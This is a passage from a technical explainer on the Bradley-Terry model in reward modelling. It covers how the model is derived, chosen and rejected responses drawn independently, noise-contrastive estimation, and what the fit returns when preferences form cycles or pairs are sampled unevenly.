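They observe that one can absorb b into the scores. This works if b is the same for every pair under a prompt, because r/b is then a valid set of scores, but it generally fails if b varies between those pairs. Take the poems A, B and C, with scores 0, 0.69 and 1.39, and let b be 1 for A against B and for B against C. Suppose A and C differ so much in style that readers find them hard to compare, and b is 3 for that pair. Readers prefer B to A and C to B with probability 2/3 each, but they prefer C to A with probability only 0.61, where Bradley-Terry requires 0.80. Readers still tend to prefer the higher-scoring poem in every pair, so the ranking is consistent, but strong stochastic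 transitivity and the cycle condition both fail.

If b differs only between prompts, Bradley-Terry scores exist for each prompt, but the same difference in fitted scores corresponds to a larger difference in quality for prompts with noisier judgements.

### A race between the options

In another derivation, the two responses race to trigger the judge's choice. Each finishes after a random time, and the judge picks whichever finishes first. If the times are independent and exponential, with rates equal to the strengths, then

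p(y ≻ z) = ∫ h(y) e^(−h(y)t) e^(−h(z)t) dt = h(y) / (h(y) + h(z)),

with t running from 0 to infinity. Hamilton and colleagues credit a psychological version of this to Audley (1960), in which the chance that a response occurs in any short interval depends on a parameter of that response alone. The race is Gumbel noise in another form, because the negative logarithm of such a finishing time is r(y) plus standard Gumbel noise. It is therefore sufficient for the pairwise formula but not necessary.

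The rates can vary over time without changing the probability, as long as their ratio stays fixed. Hamilton and colleagues derive this from the proportional hazards model, a standard model of waiting times. The assumption of a fixed ratio fits two images shown side by side better than two long texts. An annotator who reads one text before the other at first gathers evidence about only that text, so the ratio changes as they read.

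Whether the condition holds also depends on the rule for stopping. Suppose a reader collects points for either poem, and each point goes to C rather than A with probability 4/5, as their strengths imply. A reader who stops at the first point prefers C at odds of 4 to 1, and one who stops when a poem leads by two points prefers C at odds of 16 to 1. Requiring a two-point lead on every pair squares all the odds, so the cycle condition still holds and the scores double. Hamilton and colleagues derive the same kind of result for sudden-death contests that end at a fixed lead. If a reader requires a two-point lead on some pairs and a one-point lead on others, the noise scale effectively differs between pairs, and the condition generally fails.

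The condition also fails slightly if the reader stops when either poem has two points in total. The odds of B over A and of C over B are then 2.86 to 1 each, so Bradley-Terry requires odds of 8.16 to 1 for C over A, but the actual odds are 8.62 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues report that Stern (1990) studied a family of models that includes this rule. Requiring one point gives the Bradley-Terry model, and the model approaches Thurstone's as the required number of points grows.

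### Win totals and maximum entropy

Bühlmann and Huber (1963) derived the model from a requirement on the data instead of an account of the judge. Suppose each response's total number of wins contains everything that the results reveal about the strengths. Two sets of results with the same comparisons and the same win totals must then be equally probable. Take results in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and reverse all three. Each response still has one win from these comparisons, so the probability of the data must not change. Reversing a win for y over z changes the log-probability of the data by −ℓ(y, z), where ℓ is the log-odds, so

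ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = 0.

This is the cycle condition for a triangle, and the same argument works for longer loops.

The converse also holds. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-probability of the results is the sum of each response's win total times its score, plus a term that depends only on the scores and on how often each pair was compared. Given the schedule of comparisons, the win totals are then all one needs to estimate the scores. Bühlmann and Huber's requirement is both necessary and sufficient, unlike the accounts of noise and races, but it doesn't explain why judges would behave this way. In sport, the requirement has some appeal because people are used to ranking leagues by wins, and Hamilton and colleagues suggest it as a principled reason for using the model there. A response that annotators compare only once has a win total of 0 or 1, and there is no similar habit of treating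 that total as a complete summary.

The maximum-entropy argument of Henery (1986) and Joe (1988) also begins with win totals. It looks for the preference probabilities that are as close to even as possible while giving each response as many expected wins as it actually had. Closeness to even is measured by entropy, which for one comparison is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) and is highest at p = 1/2. We maximise the sum over all comparisons with a Lagrange multiplier η(y) for the win total of each response. Setting the derivative for the pair y and z to zero gives

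−log(p / (1 − p)) = η(y) − η(z),

so the log-odds are a difference of scores, with r = −η.

Fang and colleagues compare this with the role of the normal distribution and regard Bradley-Terry as a base model for pairwise comparisons. This is a reason to choose the model when one knows only the win totals, but it is not evidence that judges satisfy the condition. For example, if judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 2/3 each, and compare each pair equally often, the expected win totals are equal and the maximum-entropy probabilities are all 1/2. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce doubted whether maximum entropy applied to choice.

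### Annotators and players

Sun and colleagues ask what a developer must assume about annotators to justify the model. They give three assumptions:

1. Each response to a prompt has a fixed true utility.
2. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and always picks the response with the higher total.
3. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the same for all prompts and responses.

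The randomness comes from drawing an annotator from the population. If 80% of annotators would pick C over A, the preference probability is 0.8, even though each annotator always makes the same choice. Sun and colleagues note that the model can also be derived by placing the randomness in the comparison itself, so a good fit doesn't show whether annotators disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent.

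The logistic assumption is demanding because the three bias differences among A, B and C must be consistent with one another. Sun and colleagues point out that independent Gumbel biases of equal scale meet this requirement. A bias that raises an annotator's opinion of both responses equally cancels in the comparison. A bias toward long answers mostly cancels when two long answers are compared, because it raises the annotator's opinion of both by similar amounts, but it does not cancel when a long answer is compared with a short one. The noise is then larger for some pairs than for others, which generally breaks the cycle condition.

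For chess players or sports teams, the noise can be interpreted as good and bad days, and repeated matches show how often one beats another. Sun and colleagues find the classical model well suited to an arena in which people compare the outputs of language models. Their example has 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, each response is typically compared only once, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. The text of a response doesn't vary between comparisons, so the noise can't be interpreted as good and bad days, and one judgement on a pair is not enough to tell whether its preference probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

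Reward models avoid this problem by predicting scores from features of the text, an approach that Sun and colleagues trace to Springall (1973). They prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a suitable neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that a true utility function generates the preferences through the Bradley-Terry formula, so it supports using shared features to estimate scores from sparse data, but not the assumption that annotators' preferences have such scores. Sun and colleagues also argue that developers don't need Bradley-Terry, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order.

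### The same formula with a different score

Even if the logistic formula is right, it doesn't specify what the score measures. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies preferences between short segments of an agent's behaviour. Researchers usually assume that a segment's score is the sum of the rewards the agent collects during it. The paper keeps the logistic function but uses the segment's negated regret as the score. Regret is the amount by which the agent's actions reduce the total reward it can expect, compared with acting optimally.

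Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a summed reward of −2, so a judge who goes by summed reward prefers each with probability 1/2. But the agent has to undo the steps away, so that segment has a regret of 4 and the other has a regret of 0. A judge who goes by regret prefers the steps towards the goal with probability σ(4), or about 0.98.

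Knox and colleagues tested which score describes people better by teaching subjects a delivery game, with rewards in dollars, and asking them to compare pairs of segments. After excluding subjects who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted held-out preferences with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the segment that improved the agent's position more. The evidence comes from one small game, but the designers had made optimal behaviour hard to recognise, which should have put regret at a disadvantage.

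Both scores assign one number to each segment, so both satisfy the cycle condition, and testing the condition cannot distinguish them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but a developer treats the learned score as reward. The learned score is then the optimal advantage, which measures how good an action is relative to the best one available, and the developer trains an agent as if this score were the action's reward.

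The two interpretations can coincide for complete responses to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues show that regret and summed reward give the same preferences when both segments start in the same state and end the task, and state transitions are deterministic. Two answers that each end the conversation meet these conditions. If the conversation continues, the interpretations can differ. A judge who goes by regret may prefer a clarifying question to a hasty answer because the question makes a better answer possible later, but a judge who goes by immediate reward doesn't count that later answer.

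## When chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently

The accounts in the previous section start from a judge. Pukdee and colleagues instead give a condition on the records, which can hold even if nobody judged anything. A triplet distribution satisfies positive-negative conditional independence if

P(x, y⁺, y⁻) = P_X(x) · p₊(y⁺ | x) · p₋(y⁻ | x).

Each record consists of a prompt x drawn from P_X, a chosen response drawn from p₊, and a rejected response drawn from p₋. The two responses are independent given the prompt.

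This differs from drawing two candidate responses independently and asking a judge to pick one. Suppose both candidates come from the same distribution μ and the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with strengths h. Omitting the prompt, the probability of a record in which y beats y′ is

2 μ(y) μ(y′) · h(y) / (h(y) + h(y′)).

Unless all strengths are equal, the denominator does not split into one factor for y and another for y′. The judge's choice therefore makes the chosen and rejected responses dependent, even though the candidates were drawn independently. For example, if the rejected response is very good, the chosen one is probably very good too.

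### From independence to scores

Theorem 4.4 of Pukdee and colleagues has two halves. The first is that positive-negative conditional independence makes the preferences representable. To prove it, we divide the probability of a record in which y beats y′ by that of a record in which y′ beats y. The factor P_X(x) cancels, and the odds are

p₊(y | x) p₋(y′ | x) / (p₊(y′ | x) p₋(y | x)) = [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)] / [p₊(y′ | x) / p₋(y′ | x)].

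This is a ratio of two strengths, as the factorization in Proposition 4.2 requires, with h = p₊/p₋. The score is therefore the log density ratio,

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)].

A response scores high if it is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones, for whatever reason.

Suppose the rejected poem is A, B or C with probability 1/3 each, and the chosen poem is A, B or C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The ratios of chosen to rejected probability are 3/7, 6/7 and 12/7, which are proportional to the strengths 1, 2 and 4. A record in which C beats A has probability 4/21 and one in which A beats C has probability 1/21, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of C.

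This half of the theorem also requires p₊ and p₋ to be positive on the same responses, though the theorem doesn't state this. Suppose the source of rejected responses sometimes returns an empty text and the source of chosen responses never does. The empty text then loses every comparison, and its ratio p₊/p₋ is 0, which has no finite logarithm.

### From scores to an independent distribution

The second half starts from any representable preferences, with scores r, and constructs an independent distribution Q that has the same preferences. Pick any distribution μ that gives every response to the prompt a positive probability. Draw rejected responses from μ itself, and chosen responses from μ reweighted by the strengths:

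q₋(y | x) = μ(y | x), q₊(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. By the first half, the score under Q is log(q₊/q₋) = r(x, y) − log Z(x). This differs from r only by log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, so the preference probabilities don't change. If there are infinitely many possible responses, μ must also give high-scoring ones little enough weight to keep Z(x) finite.

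Q reproduces the preferences on every pair in the original data, but generally not how often each pair appears. The poem example uses this construction with a uniform μ. One response is drawn with probability 1/3 for each poem, and the other with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 for A, B and C. Among the records with two different poems, 21% compare A and B, 36% compare A and C, and 43% compare B and C. In the original data, each pair might have made up a third of the records.

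The theorem shows that representable preferences could have come from independent draws, but it doesn't show that they did. So Pukdee and colleagues call the two properties equivalent only "up to the choice of triplet distribution". Because μ is arbitrary, many independent distributions share the same scores. Pukdee and colleagues use this freedom in their experiments to generate triplets for a chosen target score.

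### Noise-contrastive estimation

*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) learns such a ratio to fit models that give probabilities only up to a normalising constant. It trains a logistic regression to tell real data from artificial noise. With equal amounts of both, the log-odds it learns estimate log(p_d/p_n), where p_d is the density of the data and p_n that of the noise. Since the experimenter knows p_n, adding log p_n gives an estimate of log p_d.

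If we treat chosen responses as data and rejected responses as noise, this is the score of Theorem 4.4. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) similarly requires the noise to have positive density wherever the data does. For example, noise consisting only of negative numbers cannot help estimate a density on the positive numbers.

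Their classifier takes one item at a time, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss compares two. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, analyse both approaches for models that predict y from x, such as the next word from the preceding text. In their ranking version, the model picks the true y out of a set that also contains K noise samples. When K = 1, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a score s(x, y) in place of r(x, y). The best s is log p(y | x) − log p_N(y) plus a term that depends only on x, where p_N is the noise distribution.

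Ma and Collins prove that the ranking version recovers p(y | x) given enough data, for any K, if the model can represent p(y | x) up to a normalising constant for each x. The single-item classifier also requires that this constant be the same for every x or that the model learn it for each one. Learning it is a problem in language modelling, where the number of possible x grows exponentially with the length of the preceding text. The ranking loss avoids this problem because it depends only on differences between scores for the same x, so the constant cancels. This is also why a reward model's scores are not comparable between prompts.

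*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) applies this reading to language models. It treats the preferred response as an observation from a target distribution and the rejected one as a noise sample, and finds that with a single noise sample the method is equivalent to direct preference optimization. In noise-contrastive estimation, the experimenter knows the noise distribution and can remove it from the ratio, but a developer with a preference dataset often knows neither p₊ nor p₋. The developer then cannot tell from a high score alone whether a response is common among chosen responses or merely rare among rejected ones.

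### Dependent triplets that fit exactly

Independence is sufficient but not necessary for the Bradley-Terry model to hold. Suppose poems A, B and C have strengths 1, 2 and 4, and judges compare each pair equally often. Each pair then makes up a third of the records, and multiplying that third by the preference probabilities gives the following triplet probabilities.

| | A rejected | B rejected | C rejected | Total chosen |
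|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen | 0 | 1/9 | 1/15 | 8/45 |
| B chosen | 2/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| C chosen | 4/15 | 2/9 | 0 | 22/45 |
| Total rejected | 22/45 | 1/3 | 8/45 | 1 |

The Bradley-Terry model is exact here by construction, but the chosen and rejected poems are not independent. If they were, each entry would be the product of its row and column totals. That product is 0.239 for C over A, where the actual probability is 0.267, and 0.087 for A over A, where the actual probability is 0.

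The totals also give the wrong strengths. Dividing how often each poem is chosen by how often it is rejected gives 0.36, 1 and 2.75 for A, B and C, while the true strengths relative to B are 0.5, 1 and 2. Using these totals in the formula log(p₊/p₋) would give odds of 7.6 to 1 that C beats A, instead of 4 to 1.

Some of this dependence is trivial, because no judge compares a poem with itself. Quasi-independence ignores the diagonal and requires every other entry to be the product of a factor for the chosen response and a factor for the rejected response. The Bradley-Terry model requires only quasi-symmetry, in which each entry is the product of a factor for the chosen response and a factor for the pair that doesn't depend on which response wins.

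According to *Exact tests to compare contingency tables under quasi-independence and quasi-symmetry* (2017), the two conditions coincide for tables with three rows and three columns. For example, we can draw the chosen poem from A, B and C with probabilities 3/14, 5/14 and 6/14, independently draw the rejected poem with probabilities 6/14, 5/14 and 3/14, and discard any draw in which the two are the same. The remaining records have exactly the probabilities in the table, and the ratios of chosen to rejected probabilities, 3/6, 5/5 and 6/3, are the true relative strengths.

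With a fourth poem, D, of strength 8, independent draws can no longer produce the triplets, even after discarding repeats. Let P(A, C) be the probability of a record in which A beats C. Under quasi-independence, P(A, C) · P(B, D) must equal P(A, D) · P(B, C), because both products contain the same four factors. If judges compare all six pairs equally often, we can replace these record probabilities with preference probabilities. The first product is then 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.040 and the second is 1/9 × 1/3 = 0.037. The products differ, so quasi-independence fails, although the Bradley-Terry model still fits the triplets exactly.

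When judges compare all pairs of m responses, quasi-independence imposes m(m − 3)/2 constraints beyond those of the Bradley-Terry model. That is none for three responses, two for four and 35 for ten. Given the strengths, which determine the win probabilities, the extra constraints restrict only how often each pair is compared.

The Bradley-Terry model fits if the triplets are independent and both sources can produce the same responses. But it can also fit when a test rejects independence, since the comparison schedule alone can cause the rejection. To find out whether scores exist, one has to check whether the preference probabilities satisfy the cycle condition.

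### Responses made by editing

A developer can also make one response of a pair by editing the other. The two are then strongly dependent, so the first half of the theorem does not apply, but scores may still exist.

If the dataset always records the edited version as the winner, each pair has a preference probability of 1, which no finite scores can reproduce. This happens because the outcome is certain, not because the texts are dependent. Suppose instead that judges compare the two versions without knowing which is the edit, and each version sometimes wins. If neither text appears in any other comparison, the pair isn't part of a loop of comparisons, so finite scores exist, as they do in a dataset with one pair per prompt.

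The same holds if judges compare several edited versions only with the original. Comparing the edits with each other as well creates loops. If a shorter version and a friendlier version each beat the original at odds of 2 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model requires judges to choose each edit equally often when comparing the two. If they prefer the friendlier version at odds of 3 to 1, no scores fit all three comparisons.

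Even with loops, a dataset of edited texts can satisfy the condition exactly. Ceylan and Gutmann (2018), in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, produce each noise sample by altering a data item. If p_c(u′ | u) is the probability that an alteration turns u into u′, the odds that u is the original and u′ the altered copy, rather than the other way round, are

p_d(u) p_c(u′ | u) / (p_d(u′) p_c(u | u′)).

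If the alteration is symmetric, meaning that it turns u into u′ with the same probability as u′ into u, the two p_c terms cancel. The probability that u is the original rather than u′ then follows a Bradley-Terry model with score log p_d. For example, replacing one randomly chosen word of a text with a word drawn uniformly from a fixed vocabulary is symmetric. The altered copy differs from the original in at most one word, so the two are highly dependent, yet the log-odds sum to zero around every loop.

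If the dataset labels the altered copy as chosen instead, the signs reverse and the score becomes the negative log-probability of a text among the originals, so the rarest originals score highest regardless of their quality.

Asymmetric alterations can violate the cycle condition. Suppose poems A, B and C are equally common, and an alteration turns A into B, B into C and C into A with probability 0.8, and makes the reverse changes with probability 0.2. If the original is the chosen poem, A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A at odds of 4 to 1 each, so the log-odds around the loop sum to 4.16 rather than zero. *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2024) also requires every possible alteration to be possible in reverse. An editor who corrects errors but never introduces them breaks this requirement, and the preference probabilities are again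 1.

Noise that depends on the data can improve estimation. Ceylan and Gutmann tested their method, which uses altered copies of the data as noise, on five-dimensional data concentrated at a fixed distance from the origin. Most independent noise fell inside this shell, where it was easy to tell from data, while the altered copies stayed near the data. Their method's estimation error was about a tenth of the error with independent noise. Independent noise did better for a simple Gaussian model, where it already covered the data well.

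### Responses from a stronger and a weaker generator

Pukdee and colleagues point out that developers can enforce independence by drawing the chosen response from a "good" generator and the rejected one from a "bad" generator. *CodePMP* (2024) similarly builds preference data from programs generated by a stronger and a weaker code model, on the assumption that the larger of two models from the same family writes better code.

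Let s(y) and w(y) be the probabilities that the stronger and the weaker generator write y for a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model is exact, with score log[s(y)/w(y)], if the developer samples from the two generators independently, always labels the stronger generator's response as chosen, and both generators can write the same set of texts. This score is the log-odds that the stronger generator wrote y when either generator is equally likely to be used, and it does not depend on any judge's preference.

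A hypothetical programming task with four possible programs shows how far the score can depart from quality.

| Program | Stronger generator | Weaker generator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with comments | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.0 |
| Correct, no comments | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Wrong, with comments | 0.08 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| Wrong, no comments | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The stronger generator is correct 90% of the time and the weaker one 60%. When exactly one program in a record is correct, it is the chosen one in 86% of cases, so the labels look good. But the score favours comments so much that a wrong program with comments beats a correct one without them with probability 0.77 (odds of 2.0 to 0.6). This prediction matches the data exactly, because the wrong program is the chosen one in 77% of the records that contain this pair, but a user who needs a working program would choose the correct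 one.

*CodePMP* checks its assumption by comparing the generators' abilities. Within one family, the stronger model did better on every dimension tested, while models from different families had inconsistent advantages, which could add noise to the preference data. The within-family result supports the label on average, but it does not establish that the ratio s/w ranks individual programs by quality. In the example above, the stronger generator also makes fewer errors overall.

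Choosing a much weaker generator makes the labels more reliable but the ratio harder to estimate. Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggest that if the noise is too different from the data, the classification may be too easy for the model to learn much about the data. *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes estimating ratios between very different distributions as a long-standing challenge, and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) notes that noise-contrastive estimation can be unstable when the distributions barely overlap. Small differences per token multiply over a long text. If the stronger generator gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the weaker one does, the ratio for the whole text is about 17,000.

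Developers can also create the two sources by selection. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) samples a pool of responses to a prompt and uses the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. The two are dependent because they come from the same pool. If the selection follows a fixed ranking, the higher-ranked of two responses is always the chosen one when they are paired, so no finite scores fit exactly. Pace and colleagues still report that the method improved reward models about as much as adding a similar amount of human preference data, so data that no finite scores fit exactly can be useful for training.

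Taking the best response from one pool of N and the worst from a separate pool of N would make them independent. Let u be the share of all possible responses that rank below y. For a continuous ranking, the best of N has density N u^(N−1) and the worst has density N (1 − u)^(N−1), so the score is

(N − 1) log(u / (1 − u)).

With pools of four, a response that ranks above 80% of the others scores 3 log 4 = 4.16 and the median response scores 0, so the odds between them are 64 to 1. With pools of two, the odds are 4 to 1. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the developer's choice of pool size N determines the size of the score differences.

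To learn what people prefer from two generators, a developer can show judges one response from each without revealing the source, and record their choices. A record in which y beats y′ then has probability

[s(y) w(y′) + s(y′) w(y)] · p(y ≻ y′),

where p is the judges' preference probability. The bracket is the same whichever response wins, so it cancels from the odds. The generators influence only how often each pair comes up, and the scores exist if the judges' own preferences satisfy the cycle condition.

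Suppose the developer instead uses judges only to filter the data, keeping a pair only if a judge agrees that the stronger generator's response is better. The probability of a record is then proportional to s(y) w(y′) p(y ≻ y′), and the log-odds that y is chosen over y′ are the judges' log-odds plus the difference in log(s/w) between y and y′. If the judges follow a Bradley-Terry model with score r, the filtered data follow one with score r + log(s/w). In the programming example, filtering with judges who prefer a correct program to a wrong one at odds of 9 to 1 would put the correct program without comments back ahead of the wrong one with comments, but only at odds of 2.7 to 1.

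## What the fit returns when the condition fails

When preference probabilities violate the cycle condition, no scores reproduce them, but minimising the Bradley-Terry loss still produces scores. These scores come as close to the true probabilities on the pairs in the data as any Bradley-Terry model can, by a measure that weights each pair by how often judges compared it. The scores therefore depend on how often each pair was compared as well as on the judges' preferences.

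### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Suppose a pair of responses, y and y′, makes up a share w of the records. Judges prefer y with probability p, and the model predicts q. The loss is −log q when y wins and −log(1 − q) when y′ wins, so the pair adds

w · [−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

to the average loss. The bracket is the sum of two terms:

[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] + [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

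The term without q is the entropy of the judges' choice, the loss that remains even if the prediction is perfect. The term with q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. It is the average extra loss per comparison from predicting q when the truth is p, and it is zero only if q = p. In the earlier example, where C beats A four times in five, predicting 0.5 instead of 0.8 raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.69, so the divergence is 0.19.

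Summing over all pairs and prompts gives Theorem 5.2 of Pukdee and colleagues. If no record compares a response with itself, the average loss equals a constant plus the divergence averaged over the comparison distribution. The constant is the average entropy of the judges' choices, which doesn't depend on the scores. If the preferences are representable, some set of scores makes every divergence zero, and the fit recovers the true probability for every compared pair. Otherwise the fit is a projection, the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the truth.

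The divergence is asymmetric and is larger for overconfident errors than for underconfident ones. Predicting 0.99 when the truth is 0.9 gives a divergence of 0.14 per comparison, compared with 0.07 for predicting 0.9 when the truth is 0.99.

### Matching win totals

Suppose each response has its own score, as in a table. Let w(y, z) be the share of records that compare y with z. The derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is then the sum over z of

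w(y, z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y ≻ z)].

At the minimum this sum is zero for every response y, which gives the score equations:

Σ_z w(y, z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z w(y, z) p(y ≻ z).

The left side is the share of all records that the model predicts y will win, and the right side is the share y actually wins. The fit therefore matches every response's win total, even if it gets every pair's win probability wrong. Because the loss is convex in the scores, any scores that solve these equations minimise it. If the comparison graph is connected, these scores are unique up to an additive constant.

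Bühlmann and Huber require the win totals to contain all the information about strengths. The fit uses only these totals even when that requirement fails, as the score equations show. If two groups of judges compare the same pairs equally often and produce the same win totals, the fit gives the items the same scores for both groups, however different their preferences are.

A reward model has shared parameters rather than a separate score for each response, so it need not match each response's wins. If training reaches the minimum without regularisation, the model's last linear layer satisfies a weaker version of the equations. For each feature that layer reads, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses equals the average difference implied by the model's probabilities. If one feature is length, the model reproduces how much longer chosen responses are than rejected ones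 on average, but it can be wrong about how length affects preferences for any particular prompt.

### Cycles that leave no trace

Suppose poems A, B and C have strengths 1, 2 and 4, and judges compare each pair equally often. If the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A each rise by 0.18, each poem gains as many wins against one opponent as it loses against the other, so the win totals stay the same.

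| Pair | Original probability | After the change | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| B over C | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| C over A | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The majority preferences now form a cycle, but the fit still returns scores of 0, 0.69 and 1.39. These scores don't show that judges slightly prefer A to B and B to C.

Pukdee and colleagues use balanced cycles to test their theorem on synthetic data. Sixteen random vectors serve as both prompts and responses, and a small neural network defines the true scores. One set of triplets follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For the other set, they add as many as 20 three-way cycles per prompt, balanced so that the best-fitting scores don't change. They then train networks on both sets and measure the typical error in the scores and the mean error in the pairwise probabilities.

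| Triplets | Probability error, model holds | Probability error, model fails | Score error, model holds | Score error, model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 8,192 | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The scores approach the same target in both cases, but with 131,072 triplets the error in the probabilities is more than twice as large when the model fails. That error, 0.066, was still falling at that point, so some of it is estimation error that more data would remove.

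Any preferences can be constructed this way. The score equations make the differences between actual and predicted wins sum to zero for each response, so the preferences consist of the fitted Bradley-Terry model plus balanced flows of wins around loops. The synthetic test doesn't measure how large these flows are in real preference data.

### The Borda order

If judges compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks responses in the Borda order, by their average probability of winning against the others. To see why, define

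f(s) = Σ_z σ(s − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all responses to the prompt. The number of opponents that the model expects y to beat is f(r(y)) − 1/2, because the term that compares y with itself is 1/2. The score equations make this equal to the sum of y's true winning probabilities. Since f rises with s, a response with a higher average winning probability must have a higher score.

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) proves the result for any schedule that draws the two opponents independently from the same distribution. The average then gives more weight to opponents that appear more often. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when there is hidden context, such as the identity of the judge, the fit combines the differing preferences by Borda count, which gives the same order. It credits Rajkumar and Agarwal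 (2014) with similar results for settings without hidden context.

The Borda order can contradict the majority. Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability 0.51, A to C with 0.51, and B to C with 0.99. A beats both of the others, but B has a higher average winning probability, 0.74 to A's 0.51, solely because it almost always beats C. The fit therefore puts B first and predicts that B beats A with probability 0.67, although judges slightly prefer A.

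Strong stochastic transitivity rules this out, because a response that beats another must do at least as well as the other against every third response. Tang and colleagues conclude that the fit recovers the true order under strong transitivity and uniform sampling, given enough data. The differences between its scores can still be inaccurate measures of preference strength.

### Rankings created by sampling

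When the Bradley-Terry model fails for some pairs, the scores that the fit approaches as the data grows generally depend on how often each pair is compared. If the model holds for all pairs, comparing some of them more often makes their probabilities easier to estimate but doesn't change those scores.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, so the scores are equal and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair. The average loss is 0.69, the same as for judges who choose at random. For random judges this is all entropy, whereas here 0.61 is entropy and 0.08 is divergence. We can't distinguish the two cases from the loss alone, because we don't know the entropy of the judges' choices.

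Now let the pair A and B make up half of all comparisons and the other two pairs a quarter each. A wins 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.425 of all records. By symmetry the scores have the form a for A, 0 for C and −a for B, so the score equation for A is

0.5 σ(2a) + 0.25 σ(a) = 0.425,

which gives a ≈ 0.16. The fit ranks A first, C second and B last. Giving another pair the extra comparisons produces another ranking.

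| Pair with half of the comparisons | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a third each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | all equal |
| A and B | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 | A, C, B |
| B and C | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 | B, A, C |
| C and A | −0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | C, B, A |

The judges' preferences are the same in every row, so the differences between the responses' scores come only from the sampling. In the second row, the model predicts that A beats B with probability 0.58, which is too low but correctly above one half. It predicts the wrong favorite in the other two pairs, giving A over C and C over B a probability of 0.54 each, when the true probabilities are 0.3.

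How often each pair is sampled also affects the fit when preferences contain no cycle. In the earlier example without a cycle, A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with 0.6, and A beats C with 0.9. If all pairs are sampled equally, the fitted score difference between A and C is 1.51. It rises to 1.72 if half of all comparisons are between A and C, and falls to 1.09 if only a tenth are, with the remaining comparisons split equally between the other two pairs in both cases. The ranking is the same in all three cases, but the predicted probability that A beats C ranges from 0.75 to 0.85, below the true 0.9.

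Under uneven sampling, even strong transitivity doesn't protect the ranking. Tang and colleagues construct five players whose true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, with player 2 beating player 3 six times in ten. Only four pairs ever meet:

- Player 1 beats player 2 with probability 0.99.
- Player 2 beats player 4 with probability 0.70.
- Player 4 beats player 5 with probability 0.51.
- Player 3 beats player 5 with probability 0.99.

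With unlimited data, player 3 gets a score of 4.60 and player 2 a score of 0.89, which implies that player 3 beats player 2 with probability 0.98, when the true probability is 0.40. The four observed pairs form a tree, so the scores fit each of them exactly and the training loss shows no misfit. The error arises because player 2 never plays player 5, whom they would beat with probability 0.99. The fitted scores put that probability at only 0.71, based on the results against player 4.

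Confidence intervals don't reveal the problem either. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games and computed intervals by resampling them. They took this procedure from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models. The interval was 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. These intervals measure how much the scores would vary between samples with the same schedule, so they don't show how much a different schedule would change the scores.

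### Elo ratings under misspecification

When the Bradley-Terry model fits poorly, its predictions aren't necessarily worse than those of a more flexible model. Tang and colleagues show this with Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. After each game, one player's rating rises by η(o − p) and the other's falls by the same amount, where o is the result, p is the predicted probability and η is the step size. Each update is a gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss. With many games and shrinking steps, the ratings approach the scores of the ordinary fit, where predicted and actual wins match.

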